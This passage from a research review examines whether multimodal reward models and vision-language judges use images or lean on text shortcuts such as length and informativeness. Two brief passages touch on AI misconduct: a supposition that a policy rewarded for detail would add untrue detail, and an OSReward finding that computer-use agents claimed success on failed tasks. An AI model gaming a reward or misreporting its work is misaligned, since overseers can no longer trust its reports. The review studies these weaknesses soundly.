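$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,(\tau_{\text{vision}} + \tau_{\text{reward}}), \qquad \tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here *θ*<sub>pre</sub> is the ancestor's weights, *τ* is the changes to them from later training, and *λ* is a scaling factor. A variant called DARE first sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, which reduces interference between the two sets of changes. DARE with task arithmetic scored highest on VL-RewardBench among the five merges with Tulu-2.5-RM. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

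| Evaluator | Image | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2.5-RM | None | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 38.9 |
| Tulu-2.5-RM with a caption | As text | 44.8 | 37.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision as a judge | Yes | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Best merge of the two | None | 44.8 | 38.3 | 58.8 | 44.5 |
| Best merge of the two | Yes | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.7 |

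Neither parent model reaches 50%, but the merged model scores 59.7% with the image and 44.5% without it. Weighted by group size, the hallucination pairs account for about 14 of the 15.2 points that the image adds. The image adds only 2.2 points on the reasoning pairs, so the merged model's 61% score there is poor evidence that it used the diagrams.

The best merge with Tulu-3-RM used another method, TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts where the two models moved a weight in opposite directions. This merge scored 66.0% with the image, about the same as GPT-4o, and 46.8% without it.

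Unfamiliar input is less likely to explain the drop here than with most models. Meta froze the language model while training the adapter, so the language model still works as an ordinary text model without an image.

Li, Lin and colleagues chose the merge settings, *λ* and the share of changes to keep, by testing on 400 pairs from RLAIF-V, a hallucination dataset that is also one of VL-RewardBench's sources. Most settings scored between 46% and 58%, and the standard error with 400 pairs is about 2.5 points, so chance probably influenced which settings they chose. This makes small differences between merging methods unreliable, but it can't account for a 15-point gap between two runs of the same merged model.

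The caption cascade raised Tulu-2.5-RM's score by only 4.9 points, to 43.8%. Llama-3.2-Vision was given the question but not the answers when it wrote each description, so it might leave out a detail needed to judge them. For example, it might describe a children's football match without mentioning whether there were goalposts, the detail one answer got wrong. Tulu-2.5-RM also wasn't trained to check an answer against a description. The experiment can't separate these two explanations for the small gain.

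### Choosing among exam answers

Removing the image made little difference when the merged models chose among answers to exam questions from MMMU-Pro. The benchmark's Standard version gives the question as text alongside an image, and its Vision version puts the question inside the image. Llama-3.2-Vision again wrote eight answers to each question. On the Standard version, the best VL-RewardBench merge reached 30.3% accuracy with the image and 32.1% without it. All five merges with Tulu-2.5-RM scored 0.5 to 2.1 points higher without the image. On the Vision version, all five scored 0.5 to 1.7 points higher with it.

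Li, Lin and colleagues suggest that the Standard version mostly tests reasoning, so an answer's coherence as text matters more than what the image shows. That may be true, but the scores don't support it very well. Picking one of the eight answers at random gives 29.2%, and no merge beat that by more than about three points, with or without the image. Tulu-2.5-RM alone got 29.8%. If the text were enough to find the right answer, a text-only model should beat chance by more than that. The simpler reading is that these reward models could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones on the Standard version, in which case their image gain there means little.

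On TextVQA, by contrast, the same merge scored 58.8% with the image and 36.2% without it. TextVQA questions ask about writing that appears only in the photograph.

### A category that a preference for short answers can decide

A text pattern can also dominate the score of a reward model that does receive the image. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built reward models by adding a linear head to Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models, without changing the original models' weights. The head is a list of weights that turns the model's internal activations into a single score. They trained it to rank a real caption above an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. They used nearly the same method at four model sizes.

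On the bias pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, the heads scored 99.8% at 2 billion parameters, 95.1% at 4 billion, 18.7% at 8 billion and 74.2% at 32 billion. These scores probably don't measure the ability to recognize bias, since the training captions didn't concern bias and that ability is unlikely to drop so sharply between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Li, Fan and colleagues attribute the differences to answer length. In runs with eight random seeds, the 2-billion-parameter model's heads tended to score shorter answers higher (the correlation between score and length was −0.57), while the 8-billion-parameter model's heads tended to score longer ones higher (+0.44). Two thirds of the training pairs matched exactly in length, but nothing in the training objective prevented the heads from using length.

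The change of sign is good evidence that something other than the photographs decided these scores, but answer length may not fully explain them. The heads in the repeated runs scored 96.7% and 56.9%, so they don't reproduce the 18.7%. If favouring short answers leads to near-perfect accuracy, the right answers should be the shorter ones, yet "Unclear" has more letters than "Rich" or "Poor". Yasunaga and colleagues made "unclear" the right answer every time, so any steady preference for or against it, whatever its source, will push the score towards 100% or 0%.

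The bias pairs can change which model looks better. They make up 508 of the 4,711 public pairs, so a drop from 99.8% to 18.7% on them lowers the overall score by 8.7 points. The 2-billion-parameter model leads the 8-billion one by 70.8% to 65.9% on the whole benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues set aside the bias pairs and the short visual questions, and on the five remaining categories the smaller model trails by 60.2% to 65.8%.

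### Training on text preferences alone

*BaseReward* trains a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separately on each of more than ten preference datasets, some text-only and some with images, and then scores each trained model on multimodal benchmarks with the images present. One benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench from *MM-RLHF* (2025), mixes multiple-choice, long-answer, short-answer, safety and video questions. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent for some of the training datasets.

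| Training data | Images in training | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR | Yes | 78.7 | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| RLAIF-V | Yes | 73.2 | 72.4 | 65.3 |
| Mix of smaller text sources | No | 65.6 | 84.7 | 71.4 |
| Olmo-2 | No | 59.8 | 80.0 | 71.4 |
| Ultra-Hard | No | 56.1 | 82.3 | 68.4 |
| Tulu-3 | No | 55.1 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| SHP | No | 35.9 | 68.2 | 55.9 |

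On two of the three benchmarks, the best text-only datasets, Olmo-2 (378,000 pairs) and Ultra-Hard (63,000 pairs), beat MMPR, which has 2 million multimodal pairs. *BaseReward* concludes that text-only data improve multimodal reward models, and *MSRL* (2026) likewise finds that more reinforcement learning on text improves them without more multimodal data.

The models received the images during testing, so these aren't blind scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could already interpret images before this training, so it may have learned from text what makes a good answer and applied that to what the image showed. It may also have learned preferences that predict the labels without the image. Testing the same trained models without the images would show how much each contributed, but *BaseReward* doesn't report this test.

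The bias pairs account for some of the advantage on Multimodal RewardBench. *BaseReward* also trains a model on R1-Reward, a multimodal collection of 200,000 pairs. With category scores weighted by size, that model gets 67.9%, compared with 71.4% for Olmo-2. On the bias pairs, it gets only 38.2%, compared with 85.4% for Olmo-2. Without those pairs, R1-Reward leads by 71.5% to 69.7%. *BaseReward* attributes the gains from text data to the safety and maths content of those datasets. For the bias pairs, this could mean the model learns that cautious answers are usually better, which it can do without images.

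The multimodal datasets' lead on VL-RewardBench is also less reliable than it looks, because some of the 73.2% in the table probably comes from memorized training data. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs they scored overlap with RLAIF-V. Their own models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got about 80% on the overlapping pairs, while models that had never seen that data got 60% to 64%. The advantage disappeared on the other 921 pairs.

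Another result in *BaseReward* probably doesn't show how well a text-only model scores on multimodal benchmarks. Adding a language model trained only on text pairs to an ensemble of two multimodal reward models raised the ensemble's average on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%, but left all three multimodal scores unchanged to one decimal place. If the language model's scores had entered the average for image questions, at least a few verdicts should have changed. Perhaps the ensemble used it only for text questions, since *BaseReward* recommends choosing the reward model according to the type of input.

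### Which benchmarks have a text-only score?

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench as the existing benchmarks for comparing answers about images. The table also includes Multimodal RewardBench 2. "None found" means that we found no published score, though one may exist.

| Benchmark | Text-only reward model | Nearest available evidence |
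|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 38.9% and 43.0% | Merged models without the image: 39.8% to 53.3% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | None found | Choosing "Unclear" where offered and guessing elsewhere: about 55% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | None found | Model trained on text pairs but tested with images: up to 84.7% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | None found | None |

The published blind scores for MLLM-as-a-Judge come from general models prompted to act as judges, not from trained reward models. Some of these judges are text-only language models.

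The 55% for Multimodal RewardBench follows from the benchmark's design. "Unclear" is the right answer in all 508 bias pairs, so an evaluator that always picks it there and guesses on the other 4,703 pairs scores 54.9% on average. Three of the eight judges that Yasunaga and colleagues tested with the images scored lower: Molmo-7B (54.3%), Llama-3.2-11B (52.4%) and LLaVA-1.5-13B (48.9%). A real text-only reward model might do much better, particularly if it can distinguish original LaTeX code from a model's failed attempt, or much worse if it scores definite answers above "Unclear".

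MM-RLHF-RewardBench is the benchmark where a blind score would be most useful, because training on text alone works so well there.

Text-only reward models are harder to test on Multimodal RewardBench 2 because many of its answers contain images, which these models can't read. Li, Fan and colleagues count 350 reasoning pairs in which both answers are plain text. A text-only reward model could score those pairs unchanged, but the other three tasks would need a different kind of blind test.

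The missing scores for the other benchmarks would take little work to produce. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Chris and colleagues, 2025) evaluated four language-only reward models alongside its own multimodal one. The best of the four averaged 93.1% on RewardBench, a text benchmark, compared with 90.1% for the multimodal model. None of the four was run on VL-RewardBench, where the multimodal model scored 73.1%.

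## How much do vision-language judges lose when the image is taken away?

Most of the judges tested lose very little accuracy. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Xiaohan Zou and colleagues ran six vision-language judges with and without the image on 7,756 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench. The largest image gain (accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it) was 4 points. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, two of the six did slightly better without the image. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gains in points.

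| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With | Gain | VL-RewardBench, without image | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
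| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

Zou and colleagues don't report error bars for these gains or how many verdicts changed. If removing the image changed whether the verdict was correct in 20% of pairs, the 95% interval for each gain would be about ±1 point on MLLM-as-a-Judge and ±2.5 points on VL-RewardBench. The two negative gains and the smaller gains on VL-RewardBench could then be due to chance, although all six gains on VL-RewardBench are positive.

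Larger gains from the image are possible on VL-RewardBench. The best merge that Li, Lin and colleagues made with Tulu-2.5-RM scored 59.7% with the image and 44.5% without it, a drop of 15.2 points. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B has nearly the same accuracy with the image but loses only 4 points without it.

GPT-4o's 61.1% on VL-RewardBench is well below the 65.8% that Li, Wei and colleagues published. They took the majority verdict of five runs, which probably explains some of the gap. In their tests, GPT-4o's macro accuracy rose from 60.3% with one run to 62.7% with seven. Zou and colleagues also corrected some of the benchmark's labels before scoring. But neither change explains why Llama-3.2-90B's score was higher than in the original paper, at 59.5% rather than 56.2%. These differences are as large as the gains from adding the image, so it would be a mistake to subtract one paper's blind score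 from another's sighted score.

### Informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues think the gains are small because judges favour the more informative answer, meaning the one that adds more explanation, facts or examples to a minimal reply. To measure this, they split the pairs by whether people had preferred the answer that GPT-4o, without the image, had picked as more informative. In the 68% of MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs where they had (the helpful pairs), a judge that follows informativeness is right. In the other 32% (the misleading pairs), it is wrong. Informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two groups:

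$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{helpful}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{misleading}}$$

With the image, GPT-4o got 85.3% of the helpful pairs right and 26.3% of the misleading ones, a bias of 59 points. The bias was 52.9 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A low bias doesn't make a judge good, since a coin toss gets 50% on both groups and has no bias. GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred it and in 73.7% of the pairs where they preferred the other one. Its verdicts therefore did depend on which answer people preferred, but only by 11.6 points. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal had a much smaller bias of 29.5 points, but it was worse at telling which answer people preferred, with a difference of only 7.7 points.

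When Zou and colleagues resampled MLLM-as-a-Judge to raise the share of misleading pairs from 32% to 50%, accuracy fell from above 65% to around 55%. The drop reflects the same bias. GPT-4o's accuracy is 26.3% on misleading pairs and 85.3% on the others, so with equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy has to be close to the average, 55.8%.

They argue that the balanced mix better reflects how well the judges perform, but that depends on how the judges are used. A developer whose candidate answers resemble those in the original benchmark should expect about the original 66%. In reinforcement learning, though, a model rewarded for detail would probably learn to add detail whether or not it was true, so misleading pairs would become more common.

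A judge that has trouble reading images would also be expected to show some informativeness bias. If it can't tell from the picture which answer is right, its best guess is the more informative one, because people prefer that answer 68% of the time. Khanbayov and Kurban make a related point about curated preference pairs, where the visually correct answer is usually also the more fluent one. The bias is good evidence that judges tend to choose more informative answers, but weaker evidence that informativeness distracts them from visual evidence they could have used.

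### What a small gain can hide

Zou and colleagues offer two more results in support of that stronger claim. The image gain was larger on misleading pairs than on helpful ones for every judge, and informativeness bias was larger without the image, by up to 18.6 points. These are really one result, because the difference between the two gains always equals the change in bias:

$$G_{\text{misleading}} - G_{\text{helpful}} = \text{IB}_{\text{without image}} - \text{IB}_{\text{with image}}$$

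The result still matters because it undermines the paper's description of the judges as "nearly blind to images". Suppose the image raises a judge's overall score on MLLM-as-a-Judge by 1 point and lowers its bias by 18.6 points. Given the 68:32 mix of helpful to misleading pairs, the judge must gain about 13.6 points on misleading pairs and lose about 5 on helpful ones. The image would then be changing quite a few verdicts, but the changes would mostly cancel out in the overall score.

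So the overall gain understates how much the image matters to some of these judges. Reporting the gain separately for helpful and misleading pairs would be more informative, and the separate figures wouldn't depend on the benchmark's mix of pairs.

### Comparison with length bias

Informative answers tend to be longer, so a preference for length might explain all of the informativeness bias. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, as accuracy where people preferred the longer answer minus accuracy where they preferred the shorter one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, length bias was smaller than informativeness bias for every judge: 32.9 points versus 59.0 for GPT-4o, and 9.9 versus 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

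The researchers then matched the two answers in length. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer by repeating or drawing out its content, with instructions to add no new information, and kept the pairs whose lengths ended up within five words of each other. The table shows informativeness bias, in points, before and after length matching.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.6 | 58.6 → 45.5 |
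| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 → 33.7 | 31.6 → 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 → 40.2 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 → 36.7 | 60.6 → 42.3 |

Most of the bias remains, so telling a judge to ignore length won't remove it. But the remaining figures may be too high. The padded answer is usually the less informative one, and padding makes it repetitive, so a judge that marks it down for bad writing will appear to favour informativeness. Using pairs that were already the same length would avoid this problem.

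Zou and colleagues go further and call informativeness bias the root cause of length bias. Their experiment doesn't establish that, and an earlier result counts against it. GPT-4V and Gemini gave higher scores to answers that Chen and colleagues had lengthened without changing their meaning, so length seems to have some effect of its own.

### How much depends on the labels

The bias calculation needs two labels for each pair, one for which answer is more informative and one for which is better, and both labels have problems.

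GPT-4o's prompt defines informativeness as relevance, completeness and conciseness, then instructs the model to focus on helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Conciseness is odd in a measure of how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply. The label is probably closer to a measure of which answer reads better when you can't check it than of how much information it contains. Removing accuracy from a common judging prompt also leaves helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, so a judge that couldn't check accuracy would probably agree with the label.

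When GPT-4o is both judge and labeller, some of its bias may be agreement with itself. Self-agreement can't be the main explanation, because LLaVA-1.6-34B has a slightly larger bias than GPT-4o on both benchmarks. The human labellers' agreement with GPT-4o is also high after correcting for chance, with a Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.82 on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 0.88 on VL-RewardBench.

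The other label is the human preference, which the calculation treats as always right. Zou and colleagues describe human annotators as having zero bias, but only because the annotators' own choices are the answer key. Some of those choices are wrong. In one VL-RewardBench pair, the annotators had preferred an answer that described a single track in the snow, when the photograph shows several. Zou and colleagues don't say how many such labels they corrected. When Li, Wei and colleagues checked 100 pairs, agreement between annotators averaged a kappa of 0.70, which is decent but far from perfect.

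Random label errors create informativeness bias even in a perfect judge. If 10% of the labels in MLLM-as-a-Judge were wrong, the errors would make up a larger share of the misleading pairs, because that group is smaller. A judge that always picked the truly better answer would then score about 96% on the helpful pairs and 77% on the misleading ones, a bias of 19 points. GPT-4o's bias is much larger, at 59 points, but 19 points is a large part of Phi-4-multimodal's 29.5.

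### Right answers and wrong verdicts

The paper claims that judges often choose the wrong answer to a question they can answer correctly themselves. In one example, the task was to give a detailed description of a photograph of a cat lying on a laptop. Phi-4-multimodal preferred an answer that called the laptop silver, and listed the colour among the details the other answer had missed. When it was asked to describe the photograph, it correctly described the laptop as black. It changed its verdict once it had its own description to refer to.

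Zou and colleagues show several such cases but don't report how common they are. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured a rate in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took correct answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge and made copies in which a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, was wrong. They tested whether each judge preferred the correct version, and separately asked the judge the underlying visual question.

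Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% of cases, including 16.4% where it had answered the visual question correctly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, the total was 23.5%, including 14.1% where it had answered correctly. More than half of each model's errors were therefore on questions it could answer.

This supports the claim that judges fail to apply what they can see, but informativeness bias can't explain their errors here. The altered copy keeps the wording and reasoning of the original, so the two versions are about equally informative. Park and colleagues suggest that judges rely on the description in the answer instead of their own reading of the image, which could happen with a description of any length.

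### BIRCH

Zou and colleagues propose a judging method called BIRCH that makes the model check the answers against the image before it compares them.

1. The judge gets the image, the question and both answers, and corrects each answer separately. It fixes errors, and removes claims that the image doesn't support with a note explaining why. In one example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed.
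2. It merges the two corrected answers into one, called the anchor, keeping the more accurate and detailed version wherever they overlap. The model does this in the same pass as the corrections.
3. In a second pass, the judge gets the image, the question, the original answers and the anchor, which the prompt describes as a reliable reference. It then picks the better answer.

BIRCH raised accuracy for all eight judges tested, by 2.6 to 9.8 points on the two benchmarks. It also roughly doubled the time per pair, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for LLaVA-OneVision. The table shows accuracy and bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge before and after BIRCH.

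| Judge | Helpful pairs | Misleading pairs | Bias | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 | 66.5 → 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 | 66.9 → 73.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 | 65.3 → 75.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 | 65.4 → 71.2 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 | 59.2 → 63.1 |

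BIRCH raised accuracy on both misleading and helpful pairs, so it did more than make the judges penalize detail. A simpler method, in which the judge first answers the question itself and then uses its answer as the reference, did little more than that. With this method, GPT-4o gained 5.5 points on misleading pairs and lost 4.6 on helpful ones, and its overall accuracy fell to 65.1%. This happens because the judge's own answer leaves out many details that a candidate mentions, and the judge then treats those details as errors even when they are true. BIRCH avoids this by building the reference from the candidates.

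GPT-4o still gets more than half of the misleading pairs wrong. Sometimes it copies an error into the anchor. When one question asked how many likes a TikTok user had, GPT-4o's anchor repeated the wrong answer's 5.2 million instead of the correct 5,200 million. In another case the anchor was right, but GPT-4o chose the more detailed answer anyway.

Zou and colleagues don't report running BIRCH without the image, so we don't know whether it raises image gain. It probably does, since it is designed to check claims against the image. But some of the improvement could remain without the image, because an editor who had never seen it could still guess that "Boeing 747" was too specific, and writing out corrections gives the model an extra round of reasoning before it decides.

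The check on the anchors doesn't settle this either. GPT-5 rated the correctness of Gemini's anchors at 4.4, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the original answers. But anchors combine details from two answers, and GPT-5 may have the same bias toward informative text that the method is meant to correct. Running BIRCH with the image removed from both passes would be a much better test.

### Newer judges

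GPT-4o is from 2024, and the newest judges in the image-removal test are from 2025. Scores on VL-RewardBench have since risen, with one of the reward models that Li, Fan and colleagues built on Qwen3-VL scoring 72.4%. There doesn't seem to be a published repeat of the test with 2026 models on either benchmark, but several related experiments include newer judges.

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It had 26 models score single answers from 1 to 10, first with the real image and then with a black one, and measured the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop. The average was 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.19 for GPT-5.1, so a newer judge won't necessarily react much to a missing image. At those rates, an answer that scored 9 with the image would drop to about 1.7 with Gemini 3 Pro and 7.5 with GPT-5.1.

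A judge's scores can fall without any loss of pairwise accuracy, however, because lowering both answers' scores equally doesn't change their order. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its scores fell by 0.42 of the possible range, but its pairwise accuracy fell by only 2 to 2.5 points. Gemini 3 Pro might therefore also lose little pairwise accuracy, even though the black image affected its scores so strongly.

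Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the image and varied the text in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Fourteen judges decided whether a single answer to a visual question was correct, with or without an explanation supporting it. Adding a plain explanation cut the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones. The judges became more willing to accept both kinds of answer, with no clear change in how well they told them apart.

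Generic text that only looked like an explanation made them slightly less accepting, so the effect depended on the explanation's content. This fits Park and colleagues' result better than it fits a simple preference for more information.

The newest models gave mixed results. GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4% of wrong answers without explanations and 27.1% with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations, but Gemini's increase from 61.5% to 67.7% amounts to only six of the 96 wrong answers in the main test, and Luna became more accepting on a separate dataset.

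*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) provides similar evidence from judges of AI agents that operate computers. It tested 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on whether they could tell if an agent had completed its task. The judges saw screenshots, the agent's actions and the agent's own account of what it was doing. They relied more on that account than on the screenshots, and often accepted a claim of success when the task had failed.

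Newer judges depend heavily on images when the answers themselves are pictures. In *VisionQ* (2026), judges including Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the visual outputs of computer-vision methods, with no written answers. Replacing the pictures with blank tiles or with pictures from another question lowered every judge's accuracy to between 26.9% and 33.0%, which is near chance.

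## Does training with images teach a reward model to use them?

Training a reward model on thousands of pairs with images doesn't necessarily teach it to use the images, because the training loss doesn't penalise it for relying on the text alone. It might still rely on images more than the judges in the image-removal tests, which were general models following a prompt. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues trained reward models with and without images on three public datasets, and the ones trained without images were almost as accurate on new pairs from the same dataset.

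### Removing the images in training, in testing, or in both

Each reward model started as InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a score, froze the image encoder, and trained the rest for one pass through the data. The three datasets differ in how their preferences were obtained.

| Dataset | Training prompts | Test prompts | Answers per prompt | Source of the preferences |
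|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | 1,000 | 4 | GPT-4V judged the answers |
| POVID | 16,336 | 400 | 2 | Errors added to correct answers |
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | 400 | 2 | People corrected a model's answers |

No image appears in both the training and test parts of a dataset. The next table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the test part of the dataset it trained on.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
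|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |

Training with images did have some effect. The models trained with images lost 2.8 points on average when the images were missing, and 4.6 points on VLFeedback. But most of that accuracy was available from the text. A text-only twin, which never had images, averaged 90.1%, while the image-trained models tested blind averaged 88.5%. Some of that difference may come from giving the image-trained models an unfamiliar kind of input. (With 400 test pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 87% is about 1.7 points, so the differences on RLHF-V alone mean little.)

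### Testing on another dataset

A text pattern that predicts the labels in one dataset may be useless in another, so Li, Wen and colleagues also tested each image-trained model on the other two datasets, with the images present.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

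Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on data from the training source to 68.1% on data from another source. The POVID model scored 100% on its own test set but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V.

Text patterns may not account for the whole drop. The analysis assumes that all three datasets reward faithful and helpful answers in the same way, but GPT-4V and the human annotators who wrote corrections may have applied somewhat different standards. A model that read every image correctly could still lose accuracy when the standard changed.

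The amount of training data explains little of the drop. Cutting the VLFeedback prompts by 96%, from 79,258 to 3,000, barely changed the results, and the model still scored 90.3% on POVID and 67.3% on RLHF-V. The datasets still differ in size, because four answers per prompt can yield up to six pairs, or 18,000 pairs from 3,000 prompts.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

To find out whether text shortcuts were behind the poor transfer, Li, Wen and colleagues defined a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They run a multimodal reward model's text-only twin on a test set from another source and split the set into the pairs the twin gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. SFD is the multimodal model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second:

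$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{twin right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{twin wrong}}$$

SFD would be about zero if the two models' errors were unrelated, and 100 points if the multimodal model's verdicts always matched the twin's. It ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training set and foreign test set, with an average of 39.5.

The multimodal model and its twin can still disagree fairly often when the SFD is 40. For example, if the twin were right on 60% of pairs and the multimodal model on 68%, the multimodal model would be right on 84% of the pairs the twin gets right and 44% of the pairs the twin gets wrong. The two models would then disagree on about 27% of all pairs. Given that much disagreement, the paper's statement that text shortcuts heavily dominate the scoring seems a little too strong.

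SFD is also a questionable measure of shortcuts because the pairs that the twin gets wrong may simply be harder. Suppose half the pairs in a test set are easy and half are hard. Both models get 95% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each half. The multimodal model would then score 79% on the pairs the twin got right and 54% on those it got wrong, giving an SFD of 25 points without any shared shortcut.

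Wrong labels have a similar effect. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a multimodal model that always picked the truly better answer would have an SFD of 16 points against a twin that picked it 70% of the time. That is more than the lowest of the six published values.

Sensible use of text also counts towards SFD. For example, an answer that contradicts itself is usually worse whatever the picture shows, so both models should score it lower.

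An average of 39.5 is good evidence that the two models tend to fail on the same pairs, but it doesn't show how much of this overlap comes from patterns learned in training. One way to find out would be to split each test set with a text-only model trained on a different dataset. That split would still show a gap caused by hard or mislabelled pairs, but not one caused by shortcuts specific to the original training set. A simpler test would be to remove the images from test sets the model wasn't trained to match and count the changed verdicts, but Li, Wen and colleagues report image removal only when the training and test data come from the same dataset.

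### Where the shortcuts come from

Answer length does not seem to explain most of the text-only models' accuracy, since they kept most of it on the length-balanced test sets. The RLHF-V model also scores 75.0% on POVID, where the longer answer is usually the rejected one. It should have done badly there if it had mainly learned to prefer long answers, which are usually the chosen ones in its training data.

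The way POVID was made seems to let a reward model identify the correct answer without the image. Its rejected answers are correct answers with errors added, and the additions often describe things the question didn't ask about. For example, if the question is about the colour of a bus, the rejected answer might also mention a cyclist waiting at the kerb. A reward model can learn that such extra description marks the bad answer, without checking the image for a cyclist. When Li, Wen and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in an example of this kind, neither the multimodal model nor the twin scored the correct one higher. That is a single constructed case, but the twin's 99.5% accuracy on POVID leaves little doubt that the editing is detectable from the text.

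In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of error injection in general. They also point out that preference data can reveal the source of each answer. In the MM-RLHF dataset, the chosen answers often come from stronger models. In part of the data behind InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, a single model wrote all the rejected answers.

Li, Fan and colleagues trained a scoring head to prefer human captions to a vision-language model's captions of the same images. It scored only 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, and whenever they used it to choose among a model's captions, it picked ones with more invented objects. Presumably it had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when a model wrote all the candidates.

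Making the image necessary doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn enough from it. In another run, the rejected captions were real captions belonging to other images, so the text alone couldn't settle which caption was right. The head reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the untrained model. Matching a caption to its picture usually takes only a rough idea of the topic, and a head that scores topic can rate an accurate and an inaccurate description of the same scene equally. (Li, Fan and colleagues had much more success with captions in which they changed one fact.)

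Li, Wen and colleagues also suggest that text patterns are easier to learn than visual ones because images contain so much detail. They tested this by letting the model divide each image into more tiles, which makes fine detail easier to pick up. Accuracy on matching data stayed the same. Transfer improved slightly for the POVID and RLHF-V models, and going from 6 to 12 tiles hardly reduced SFD. Larger models transferred better overall, but those trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V at every size from 2 to 8 billion parameters.

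### Can a model learn both the shortcut and the image?

A model that relies on a text shortcut may have learned nothing from its images, or it may have learned to read them but still follow the text. Experiments with planted text cues have produced both outcomes, but none of them trained a reward model for written answers.

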